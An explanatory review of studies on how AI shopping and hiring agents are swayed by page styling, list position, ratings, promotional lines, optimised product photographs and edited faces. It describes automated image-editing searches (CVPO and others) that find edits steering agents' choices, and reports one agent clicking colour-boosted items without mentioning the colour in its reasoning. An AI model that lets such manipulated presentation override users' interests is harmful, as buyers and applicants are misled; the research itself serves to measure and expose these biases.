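
Blurring the whole product card reduced clicks in nearly every setting, but blurring only the photo usually made little difference. The card contains the title, price and rating, which an agent working from screenshots cannot read any other way. With a 4-pixel blur over the card, OpenAI's agent clicked the target in 2% of trials and mentioned it in 6%. Most of the time, the agent apparently could not identify the item, rather than recognizing it and preferring a sharper card. Blurring the photo matters less because the title of a laptop listing already gives the processor,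 memory and screen size.

Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception. A 1-pixel blur on the photo alone cut its click rate from 32% to 6%, its lowest rate for any variant, while a 4-pixel blur cut it to 10%. If missing information were the cause, the stronger blur should have lowered the rate more. Slight blur may make a listing look low-quality or faulty to this model, but the study did not test this.

The content of a photo can still matter despite these results. Blurring a photo keeps its colours and general composition, and editing what a photo shows can shift choices substantially.

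### What the averages hide

The five variants that UI-TARS clicked most all changed the font or text size, although Yu and colleagues describe fonts as a minor influence. Text at 24 pixels came first, followed by 22-pixel text and the typefaces Courier, Helvetica and Roboto. Fonts also had large effects on other agents. Arial doubled GLM's click rate, from 28% to 56%, and cut Qwen3-VL's from 32% to 10%. Each rate covers up to 250 trials, so two rates would seldom differ by more than about 9 points by chance alone.

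Fonts therefore often have large effects on individual agents, but the effects differ in direction and mostly cancel when averaged across agents. Fonts may matter little to a shop whose customers use many different agents, but a shop that knew which agent most of its customers used might gain a good deal from the right typeface.

The choice of target limits the findings more seriously. The target was always the first item, so every style change applied to an item that already had the best place in the list. The study does not show whether an orange background would help the thirtieth item, and it could not help if the agent stopped scrolling before reaching it. The study also used only one target per page, and some were odd candidates for "best". The Amazon target was a basic laptop with 4 GB of memory, so an agent that clicked it because of its background was probably serving the user badly.

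Only one item on each page had unusual styling. If every seller had an orange card, the contrast would disappear, and presumably most of the advantage would too. On a large marketplace, the platform, rather than the seller, usually controls the background, typeface and position of each card, and it could sell a highlighted card or a higher place in the list.

Yu and colleagues suggest that successful variants work by attracting the agent's attention, because variants with high click rates tend to have high mention rates. This explanation fits OpenAI's agent better than GLM. On a green background, GLM clicked the target in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%, slightly less often than on the unaltered page. If the model that judged the reasoning was right, GLM clicked the target without mentioning it in at least 37% of trials. A developer who checked only the written reasoning would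 miss much of colour's effect on GLM.

### Ratings and prices when the agent sees only text

Yu and colleagues did not change prices or ratings in the page study. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested both, using agents that received the text of each page but no images. The same group later edited product photographs in *Visual Persuasion*. Their software for the earlier study, ABxLab, sits between a website and the agent and edits each page before the agent reads it.

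In each trial, the agent opened two product pages in separate tabs and had to add one of the products to the cart. The two products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category and had similar prices and ratings. In some trials, ABxLab added a line under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, or a two-for-one offer. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and had 30 people make 50 choices each.

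The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection in the original pairs.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
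| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

Most models chose by rating first and price second. When the two products had the same rating, the lower price had a larger effect, which rose, for instance, from 30 to 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Whether the prices differed mattered more than how much they differed, and even doubling the price had only a modest further effect.

Cherep and colleagues treat the gap between agents and people as a sign of bias. This is fair for tab order, which is irrelevant to the purchase, but less clearly so for price and ratings. Someone who delegates a purchase without further instructions may well want the cheaper of two equally rated products, so an agent that nearly always picks it could be doing a better job than a paid participant with no stake in the result. The criticism is stronger for ratings than for price, because the researchers cite evidence that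 customer ratings often track product quality poorly.

Order influenced most models more when the products had equal ratings and prices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 points to 47. GPT-5's order effect shrank, from a 17-point preference for the first product to a 5-point preference for the second that could be due to chance. If appearance works similarly, tests with nearly identical products will show larger visual effects than would occur in a market where products differ.

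A sentence about the user in the prompt could also override the usual pattern. Stating that the user distrusted experts almost eliminated the effect of the added lines, and stating that the user had a tight budget made price dominate the choice. The models followed these preferences almost as fixed rules, even when that meant choosing an option that was much worse in other respects.

### Pricing a place on the page

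In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with photos, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The agents saw all the options at once and could not scroll or open a product page. For each of eight product categories, the researchers made 500 versions of the page with random positions and labels, and random changes to price, rating and number of reviews.

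They then fitted a model in which each product $j$ has a total appeal $U_j$, the sum of separate contributions from the product itself, its row and column, its labels, its price, its rating and its reviews. The chance that the agent picks product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

An unbiased agent choosing among eight identical products would pick each position 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the second position in the top row about 27% of the time and the bottom-left corner 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured the top-left corner, at about 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker preference for the top row and also favoured positions on the right. No single position is best for every agent, so a platform can't simply sell "first place" as it does for human shoppers.

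The same estimates give each advantage a price. If an advantage adds $\beta$ to a product's appeal, and $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is the (negative) weight on the logarithm of price, the seller can multiply the price by

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta/\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

and keep the same chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4 the top row adds 1.224 and the weight on price is −1.623, so $\lambda$ is about 2.13, a price rise of 113%.

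| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures, such as the claim that the top row offsets a doubled price, call for caution because they extend the fitted curve well beyond most of the data. About two-thirds of the random price changes in the experiment were smaller than roughly a third of the original price. A "Sponsored" label had the opposite effect to the platform's endorsement, lowering a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 8% and 9%. A seller who buys a better position therefore loses a little of the benefit because of the label.

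Some errors in this study came from perception. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose the better one 72% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. Some of the models' explanations treated all the listings as the same, while others mentioned the difference but dismissed it, for example by calling a lower price a display error.

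Price equivalents don't carry over well from one experiment to another. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models text descriptions of two matched products, added a promotional sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it half the time. Six kinds of sentence won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the premiums that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. These premiums are far below those for the "Overall Pick" label, probably in part because price was the main remaining difference between the two products. The results also show that selection rates can hide large differences in strength between cues that win nearly every time.

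No experiment has measured how large a price difference a coloured background can offset, but a rough comparison with ratings is possible. In the page study, the average gain took the click rate from about 30% to 42%, which multiplies the odds of a click by about 1.7. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a rating higher by 0.1 multiplies the odds of selection by 1.6 to 2.3. A bright background may therefore help a product about as much as an extra tenth of a star. The agents, pages and products differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Visible facts can also limit an image's effect. In a small test in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a low rating weakened the effect of a doctored package photo without removing it.

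### Position bias without a picture

Much of the effect of a product's position on a page may have little to do with vision. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain list of product data and no images, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect, with or without images. An agent's preference for the top of a screenshot may be partly a preference for whatever comes at certain points in its input.

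Images seem to strengthen models' position bias. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash images of shop shelves and rotated the products through four shelf levels. The models chose products on the bottom shelf less often than chance would predict, and this avoidance was weaker when they received the same shelf as text.

Kim and colleagues also separated the effect of position from the effect of the letters that models use to name their choice. In one test, they painted over the products in real shelf photos, leaving only the letters. Qwen3.8-Flash still answered "A" 45% of the time, compared with the 9% expected if it chose evenly. Many web agents choose among numbered or lettered elements on a screenshot. If an experiment always put "A" at the top left, a preference for the letter would look like a preference for that position.

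Having to search for information may matter as much as the format. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), ten models searched for evidence to answer questions. Swapping the order of two documents on the first page of search results shifted the answers of nine models by between 7.6 and 66 points. When the models received all the documents in full, only one of the ten showed a detectable effect. The two conditions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but the result is consistent with the page study, where agents could stop scrolling at any time.

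Agents also check fewer product details when each request carries a cost. Market Business News reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University made models request each detail separately. With a vaguely worded goal, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free and 29% when each carried a simulated cost of $10. They often did not request the package weight. Extra steps take real agents time and computing, so a long page could have a milder version of the same effect.

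### Newer models and human shoppers

Most of the models in the page study, in ABxLab and in the first version of the screenshot study date from 2025 or earlier. A later poster on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It describes the same general pattern, with position effects that differ by model, a penalty for sponsored products and a large benefit from the platform's endorsement. The details can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row.

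Two tests from late 2026 used text listings only. In the November test, which Search Engine Journal published, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each chose a Christmas present from ten invented listings. They chose the listing with the best rating, 4.9 stars, 78% of the time and the one with a genuinely lower price 16% of the time. Some lists included an obviously fake offer with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the others'. The models bought it 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time otherwise. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time.

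An October test, also in Search Engine Journal, gave three Claude models the same 20 real products for each of six searches, and the three never all chose the same favourite. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 often picked the product with the most reviews. In one case they relied on a count of 447,221 in Shopify's catalogue, although the seller's own page showed 6,537. With these models at least, a seller who can inflate the review count has less need to improve the product's photograph. Position had a smaller and less consistent effect. In eight further searches, moving the catalogue's top product from first to last cut Haiku's choices of it from 28 to 11 out of 80, and Sonnet's only from 15 to 11.

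Whether agents are more biased than people depends on the task. ABxLab found much larger order effects in some models than in its 30 participants, and Kim and colleagues found that models favour the top of a shelf image several times more than people do. But in the same simulated shop, a "SPECIAL" sign multiplied purchases of a product by 1.40, close to the 1.37 to 1.54 measured for displays in real American stores. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in people than in AI agents when both chose among songs in 48 display positions, perhaps because people tire of a long list.

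## Finding visual preferences by editing images

The page experiments varied features that researchers had listed in advance, such as colours, typefaces and positions. Photographs are harder to study this way, because two pictures of a chair can differ in many ways and nobody knows beforehand which of them matter to a model. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues used an automated search. An image editor alters a photograph, a model chooses between the versions, and the edits it repeatedly chooses indicate what it favours. Testing a huge collection of existing photographs would be slow, and the collection might not contain the features that matter.

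### Inferring preferences from choices

The approach relies on revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. An economist can infer what people value from what they choose, without asking them. This suits models because their stated reasons can leave out what influenced them. GLM, for instance, often clicked the item on a green background without mentioning the color.

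Cherep and colleagues give each image $a$ a utility $U(a)$, a number for how strongly the model tends to choose that image in a given task. The chance that image $a$ beats image $b$ depends on the gap between their utilities:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(U(a) - U(b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results. Images with equal utility each win half the time. If a chair in a sunlit room beats a chair against a white wall 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the utility gap is

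$$U(\text{sunlit}) - U(\text{plain}) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Only the gaps between utilities matter, because adding 5 to every image's utility would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The formula also predicts the results of contests that haven't been run. Suppose the plain chair also beats a badly lit one 75% of the time. The two gaps add up to about 2.20, so the sunlit chair should beat the badly lit one 90% of the time. If it wins much more or less often than that, a single utility per image is too simple a description of the model's choices.

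Researchers can also add a term for the order of the options. If being shown first added 0.5 to an option's score, the sunlit chair would beat the plain one 83% of the time when it came first and 65% when it came second. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses such a term for language models choosing between ways to run a hospital emergency department. More simply, Cherep and colleagues show each pair in both orders and set aside contradictory answers.

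### How the search works

The search revises written instructions for an image editor, Google's Nano Banana, rather than adjusting pixels directly. For products, the basic instruction is to make the product more appealing to shoppers without changing the product itself. The researchers call the result of applying this instruction once a zero-shot edit. The search then looks for additional instructions that make the image win more often.

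Cherep and colleagues designed their own method, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), as a contest between two edited versions of the same photograph. For a chair, it works like this:

1. The editor makes two versions, perhaps one on a terrace and one in a living room.
2. Three judges compare them, each in both orders. A judge that picks the same version both times casts a vote, and a judge that changes its answer casts none.
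3. Each judge also describes the strengths and weaknesses of the version it rejected and explains what would have made it choose that version.
4. Using this feedback and the record of earlier rounds, a language model writes three new sets of instructions for the losing version, and the editor makes an image from each.
5. The three new images compete against the current winner, and the best of them replaces the loser.
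6. The process repeats for at least 10 and at most 30 rounds, and it stops early if the vote is close to even.

Stopping at an even vote is sensible because, under the formula, the two versions then have about the same utility, so the latest revisions have brought no clear gain. A better image may still exist. Three votes can't split evenly, so the search must either stop at a two-to-one vote as close enough or continue until one judge casts no vote and the other two disagree.

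The three judges are all the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, with different role descriptions, so they are not fully independent. In one of the product roles, the model judges which version would make more people want to buy the product, so the search partly follows the model's prediction of human taste. These predictions may be poor, since *Do Vision–Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* reports that models predict high persuasiveness too often.

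The researchers also adapted two methods for improving text. One is *Feedback Descent* (2025), which can improve anything written as text, such as code that draws a unicorn. An evaluator compares each new attempt with the best one so far, picks the better one and explains how to improve. In the image version, VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD), the evaluator compares one new image with the current best in both orders, with up to three tries to get a consistent answer. If the new image wins, it becomes the current best. The search ends after a run of new images fail to win.

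VisualTextGrad (VTG), adapted from TextGrad, uses a language model to criticise the editing instructions, then rewrites them in response. It never checks whether the new image beats the old one, so the instructions can change for 30 rounds without making the image more likely to win.

VTG always ran for all 30 rounds because it had no rule for stopping early. VFD averaged 24.9 rounds and CVPO 17.4, but CVPO makes three new images per round, or about 50 per photograph. When Cherep and colleagues limited CVPO to one new image per round, its images still beat VFD's in direct contests, though by a smaller margin.

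### Four tasks and nine models

Nine models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba chose between pairs of images in four tasks: choosing a product, a house, a hotel and a job applicant. Each task had 100 starting images. The products came from 20 popular categories in an Amazon dataset, the houses all had prices near the average, and the hotel pictures showed rooms and lobbies. The applicants were computer-generated people. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

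The two images in a pair always showed different items, such as an edited photograph of one chair and the original photograph of another. This is closer to real shopping than comparing two versions of the same item. Some chairs are better than others, but these differences should mostly cancel out because every chair appeared in both edited and unedited form.

The original photographs also went through Nano Banana once, to give them a similar resolution and a square shape. This makes it less likely that the models chose the edited images only because an AI system had processed them, although the final images went through Nano Banana many more times.

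The table shows how often the models and human participants chose each version. The figures for the models are averages over all nine.

| Search method | Chooser | Original | One-step edit | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPO | Models | 28% | 55% | 70% |
| CVPO | People | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| VFD | Models | 28% | 53% | 73% |
| VFD | People | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| VTG | Models | 30% | 57% | 67% |
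| VTG | People | 30% | 62% | 62% |

The percentages in each row add up to about 150 because three versions form three kinds of pair, each pair has one winner, and each version appears in two of the three kinds. If editing made no difference, every version would win 50% of its contests.

One-step edits raised the selection rate by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points over the originals, depending on the task and method. Further search with CVPO or VFD often added another 10 to 30 points, while VTG sometimes added almost nothing. Most of the average gain therefore comes from a single request to an image editor, which any seller can make. But as with the orange cards, the advantage is relative, so the average seller would gain nothing if all sellers did this.

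### Which search wins with which model

A second experiment compared the final images from the three methods with each other. The figures in each row again add up to about 150%, because each method's images were compared with those of the other two.

| Chooser | VTG | VFD | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 13% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14% | 59% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 56% | 77% |
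| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 57% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 63% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 68% | 54% |
| People | 51% | 48% | 52% |

Every image in this table is the product of a full search, so a high number for CVPO doesn't mean that the model is especially easy to sway. The selection rates for originals and final images are a better measure of that. With CVPO's images, Qwen3-VL showed the largest difference, choosing originals 22% of the time and final images 73%. GPT-5.2 showed the smallest, at 33% and 67%.

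The two Claude models differ from the rest. Haiku preferred VFD's images to CVPO's by 14 points, Sonnet had no clear preference between them, and both chose VTG's images more often than any other model did. This is probably because Gemini 3 Flash judged every search. Edits survived only if Gemini preferred them, so a feature that only Claude preferred would probably have dropped out early. The table therefore shows how well one model's preferences carry over to others, not which images each model would prefer most. A seller who ran the search with Claude as the judge might find different edits, perhaps ones that work better on Claude.

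Gemini 3 Flash's preferences carried over well to other models. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick come from other companies, yet their results are closer to Gemini 3 Flash's than Gemini 3 Pro's are. Similar training data or related vision encoders could explain this, but the study did not test either. Images that a seller tunes on one cheap model will probably work on many others.

### Where a single utility breaks down

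The simple formula doesn't explain the results of both experiments. In the first, against originals and one-step edits, VTG's final images were selected 67% of the time on average and CVPO's 70%. Fitted to those results, the formula predicts that VTG's images would win about 45% of their direct contests with the other two methods' images in the second experiment, but they won 19%. VFD's images did slightly better than CVPO's in the first experiment but worse in the second. Cherep and colleagues note that neither people's nor models' rankings in the direct contests follow from the first experiment.

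One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that models' preferences depend on the alternatives. A chair in any pleasant room may beat one against a white wall. When both chairs are in pleasant rooms, the choice may depend on which room is more lavish. VTG's hotel edits tended toward beige, grey and soft furnishings, while CVPO's added gold columns, deep greens and onyx surfaces.

Language models show similar inconsistencies in text. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They tested a rule that any single set of utilities with independent random noise must obey. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

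$$P(A \text{ beats } C) \geq \max\big(P(A \text{ beats } B),\ P(B \text{ beats } C)\big)$$

The models broke this rule more often than random variation would explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

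Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and draws each answer from one of them. A statistical model based on this idea often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely, and for Gemma 4 31B one was enough in three of the four tasks. The experiments used no images, so they can't establish what happened with the edited photographs. They are still a reason to treat a utility as a summary of choices within one kind of comparison, which may not predict choices in another.

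Models' preferences between products may be steadier than their preferences between presentations. Kim and colleagues tested models on shelf images and estimated separate effects for the product, its position and its letter label. They found that newer models kept their product preferences when the camera angle or the question's wording changed. Position and lettering still mattered, and labelling a product A raised the odds that a model chose it by up to 8.8 times. If the effects had not been separated, a product's estimated utility would have included the advantage of its label.

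### Turning edited images into themes

Searching with three methods on 400 photographs produced 1,200 final images, too many to summarise easily by eye, so Cherep and colleagues automated the summary. A vision-language model compared each original with its final version and described the differences. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped the closest descriptions.

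A language model then summarised each group in 50 words or fewer. The program merged the groups repeatedly, roughly halving their number each time, from 100 descriptions to 50, then 25, and eventually one. At each level after the first, the language model summarised the summaries from the level below. These layers of summaries let a reader trace a broad theme back to particular images, but an early mistake can spread to the levels above.

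The table gives examples of the themes for all three search methods. The division into two columns is a rough one.

| Task | Light, setting and framing | Changes to the item or what comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Warm lighting, city views, richer or more neutral colours | Velvet and marble furniture, murals, fireplaces, champagne, formally dressed staff |
| Houses | Twilight skies, lit windows | Pools, patios, outdoor kitchens, new siding, mature trees, no power lines |
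| Job applicants | Office backgrounds, closer framing | Business suits, glasses, smiles, restyled hair |
| Products | Furnished rooms, gardens, golden light | People using the product, promotional text, changed materials, visible contents |

Cherep and colleagues found similar themes across the three methods and take this as a sign that the themes reflect stable preferences in the models. At least some of the similarity has a simpler explanation. All three methods used the same image editor, were guided by Gemini 3 Flash, and had instructions that suggested what to change. For hotels, the instructions listed ambiance, decor, amenities, participants and staging, so it is unsurprising that the themes include lighting, furniture and added guests.

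The themes also describe what the edits changed, and some of those changes may not have made an image more likely to be chosen. If the editor adds a plant whenever someone asks for a more appealing room, plants will become a theme even if they don't affect any model's choices. VFD and CVPO keep only edits that win contests, but a plant that has no effect can be kept alongside a lighting change that helps the image win.

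### Testing the themes directly

Cherep and colleagues tested whether CVPO's themes influence choices by putting them into a single editing instruction for each task and applying it in one step, with no search. For hotels and houses, the resulting images came closer to the fully optimised ones than plain one-step edits did. For job applicants, they did slightly better than the optimised images, but for products they did worse than the plain edits.

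The researchers then repeated the test on 20 new images per task to check whether the themes worked beyond the photographs used in the search. The themed edits beat the plain ones significantly in three of the four tasks. A seller could therefore use a published list of themes without running a search, at least for some kinds of image.

Products probably did worse because a single list covered too many kinds of item. A setting that suits a frying pan may look absurd behind a bed. When the researchers made a separate list for each product category, models chose the themed images 59.2% of the time, plain one-step edits 55.9% and originals 35.9%. Cherep and colleagues say separate lists fix the problem. The themed edits no longer do worse than plain ones, but the evidence that they do better is weak, since the 3.3-point gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.1).

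The test is also weak because the themed instruction differed from the plain one in more than its list of themes. It gave the editor a role, such as interior designer or marketing expert, and told it to make substantive changes rather than small ones. Some of the benefit could come from bolder editing in general. A fairer comparison would have included the same role and the same push toward larger changes in the plain instruction.

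The test also can't show which themes matter, because it applied them all at once. The applicant instruction combined a suit, an office, closer framing, a smile and office equipment, and a single feature, such as the suit or the smile, might account for nearly all of the effect. Finding out would require edits that change one feature at a time, as the page experiments did with styles.

### Whether people share the models' taste

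People also preferred the edited images to the originals, at rates close to the models' averages, so the models' choices may partly reflect human taste. This comparison is based on 1,920 choices by 64 of the 154 participants across three experiments.

When people chose between an original and a final image, they picked the final one 83% of the time for job applicants, 76% for houses, 72% for hotels and 66% for products. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a utility gap of almost 1.1. The models' selection rates imply a similar figure of roughly 76%.

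This comparison may make people look less easily swayed than they are. For the models, the analysis excluded pairs where the answer changed with the order of the images, but for people it kept every choice. Excluding contradictory answers tends to push the remaining results away from 50%. In the earlier hypothetical test, it raised the sunlit version's selection rate from 70% to 83%. With the same exclusions, people might have shown a stronger preference for edited images than the models did.

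People may also have relied on appearance because they were in a hurry. The researchers aimed to pay $12 an hour, but participants in this experiment finished so quickly that they earned over $26 an hour on average. Someone actually buying a house would look for longer and care about much more than the photograph.

The direct comparisons between search methods are better evidence of a preference specific to models. Models chose VTG's images only 13% to 31% of the time, while people chose them 51% of the time. In the human results, no difference between methods was statistically significant. With 50 people and 1,600 choices, the experiment was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would easily have detected one as strong as the models'. Cherep and colleagues also note on their project page that people distinguished between the methods less clearly than the models did.

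For the hotel images, people chose VTG's calmer rooms 53% of the time and CVPO's more lavish ones 47%. The difference could be chance, but people clearly didn't share the models' strong preference for CVPO's images. If a hotel kept editing its photographs to appeal to agents, later edits might therefore make agents more likely to choose it without having the same effect on human guests.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Models and people share a broad preference for attractive settings over plain ones, which models could have learned from people's photographs and captions. Models also have strong preferences among attractive images, and people don't seem to share these preferences.

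Kim and colleagues separated the two more precisely. They measured how strongly models favour products near the top of a shelf image, compared this with data on human attention, and removed only the part that exceeded the human preference. Doing the same for edited photographs would require humans and models to choose between the same pairs for each kind of edit.

### Presentation or substance

In a summary for general readers, Cherep and colleagues say the edits change lighting, background or styling but "never the actual object". Some of the themes seem inconsistent with that description. A pool adds to the value of a house, new siding changes the building, and a different material makes a different product. The search instructions also explicitly allowed changes to hotel amenities.

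An agent that prefers a house with a pool isn't necessarily biased, because a pool is relevant to most buyers. If the pool exists only in the edited photograph, the listing is false, and the agent's error is relying on it. Preferring the same house when it is photographed at sunset is a different problem, because the house hasn't changed.

The paper is more careful than the summary. Cherep and colleagues define identity as the underlying house, hotel space, product or person, and they allow attributes and minor amenities to change. They accept that it is hard to say how much these changes should rationally add to an option's appeal, but they include them because real sellers can make the same changes, either to the property or to its photograph.

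They also checked whether people could still recognise the edited items. Participants matched originals with CVPO's final versions in sets of ten, and two people attempted each of the 400 pairs. Both got it wrong for only 11 pairs, ten of which showed job applicants, so the edits rarely made an item unrecognisable. But the check doesn't show that the edits left the important details unchanged, because people can easily match two photographs of a house even when only one has a pool.

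The authors' answer is enough to establish that a seller can steer agents by editing photographs, whether the successful edit adds a sunset or an imaginary pool. The results don't show how much irrelevant features bias a model, because the edits combine relevant and irrelevant changes. Lighting and background alone could account for a large or small share of the effect.

The product results give the best indication of how much presentation alone affects selection, because the product edits mostly changed the setting. On new product images, a plain one-step edit raised the selection rate from 35.9% to 55.9%. Some of this increase may still come from relevant changes, such as adding a hand that shows the size of a bag.

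Clothing is the hardest case to classify. A recruiter might reasonably see a suit as a sign that an applicant prepared for an interview, but it is weak evidence of whether the person can do the job. It is even weaker evidence in these images, because the image editor added it. Whether a model should ignore clothing depends on the job and the photograph's purpose, and the task specified neither. The models only had to choose which of two candidates they would recommend hiring.

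## How a person's appearance changes model judgments

The edits to the job applicants' portraits changed clothing, setting and expression together, so the results don't show how much each change mattered. Comparing photographs of different people has the same problem. If a model rates a woman in a hospital corridor as better educated than a man in a kitchen, it may be responding to her face, her white coat or the corridor. More photographs won't help if the women in the collection wear white coats more often than the men, because the model's response to the coats will still look like a response to gender.

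Researchers can test whether one feature of a person's appearance affects a model's judgment by editing only that feature in a photograph. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 48 real photographs of people at work. The researchers made ten versions of each, changing the race and gender of the face but keeping the clothes, pose, background and lighting. If a model's answer differs between versions, the cause is either the change in race or gender or a side effect of the editing, such as a slightly altered expression.

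They also compared these edited pictures with VisBias, an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs. For each racial group, they measured how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses about salary and education departed from its overall guesses. For Black people, the departure in salary guesses was about a fifth as large in the edited pictures as in VisBias, while the departure in education guesses was twice as large. Uncontrolled photographs can therefore exaggerate or hide a bias, although the comparison is rough because the two collections contain different photographs.

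Faces alone still had strong effects. When GPT-5 had to choose which of two versions of a person earned more, 71% of the match-ups between demographic groups were nearly one-sided, and for Gemini the figure was 79%. Both models tended to pick men, and in most match-ups they picked Black women less often than the other group. When the question was whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models tended to pick women, and at most 7% of match-ups were nearly one-sided. As with the identical chairs, a slight preference can be enough to produce a one-sided result.

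### Age, body type and clothing

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested many more features in *StylisticBias*. They generated 500 faces against a white background and made about 50 versions of each, with one change per version, such as glasses, a beard or different clothes. After they dropped changes that were implausible or hard to see, 15,726 images remained. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters chose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "competent" or "incompetent" and "wealthy" or "poor". Each model answered every question 12 times per image, with the order and lettering of the options varied.

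If $\phi_i(x)$ is the share of answers to question $i$ that favour the person in image $x$, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta_i = \phi_i(x_{\text{edited}}) - \phi_i(x_{\text{original}})$$

An average of 0.10 over all questions and faces means that the edit made favourable answers 10 percentage points more common.

Among the unedited faces, scores varied most by age and body type, with models describing elderly and obese people less favourably. Kolli and colleagues measured this variation as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. With three age groups, 0.075 implies a gap of roughly 0.16 to 0.18 between the most and least favoured groups, compared with 0.06 for gender.

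These comparisons use different faces instead of making a single edit to the same face, so other differences between the faces could affect the results. For example, the image generator may have given older people other unflattering features. The uniform framing, lighting and neutral expressions rule out many other explanations, but not that one. The low rank of ethnicity also depends on the questions, since race had a strong effect when Chen and colleagues asked about income.

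Clothing had the largest effect of any edited feature. The table shows how much some outfits changed the share of favourable answers, in percentage points relative to the unedited portrait.

| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Smart casual | +8.2 | +12.6 | +17.3 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |

In Kolli and colleagues' table, every outfit does better with age, and the gap between smart casual and streetwear stays at about 15 points. This weakens their conclusion that age amplifies the effect of clothing, which they base on smart casual clothes helping an elderly person twice as much as a young one. The framing of the pictures may explain why every outfit does better with age. The clothing pictures show the whole body, while the unedited portraits show only the head and shoulders. The face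 is smaller in a full-length picture, which might make signs of age less visible.

Comparing outfits with each other avoids this problem, and the effect is still large. Business clothes beat worn-out clothes by about 28 points for thin people and 30 points for obese people.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because clothes are evidence of style and a model can fairly call someone in a good suit stylish. Across all the edits, answers shifted most on whether the person was stylish (24 points) and wealthy (11 points), and hardly at all on whether they were honest, loyal or trustworthy. The averages over 25 questions combine answers that clothes can justify with answers that they can't.

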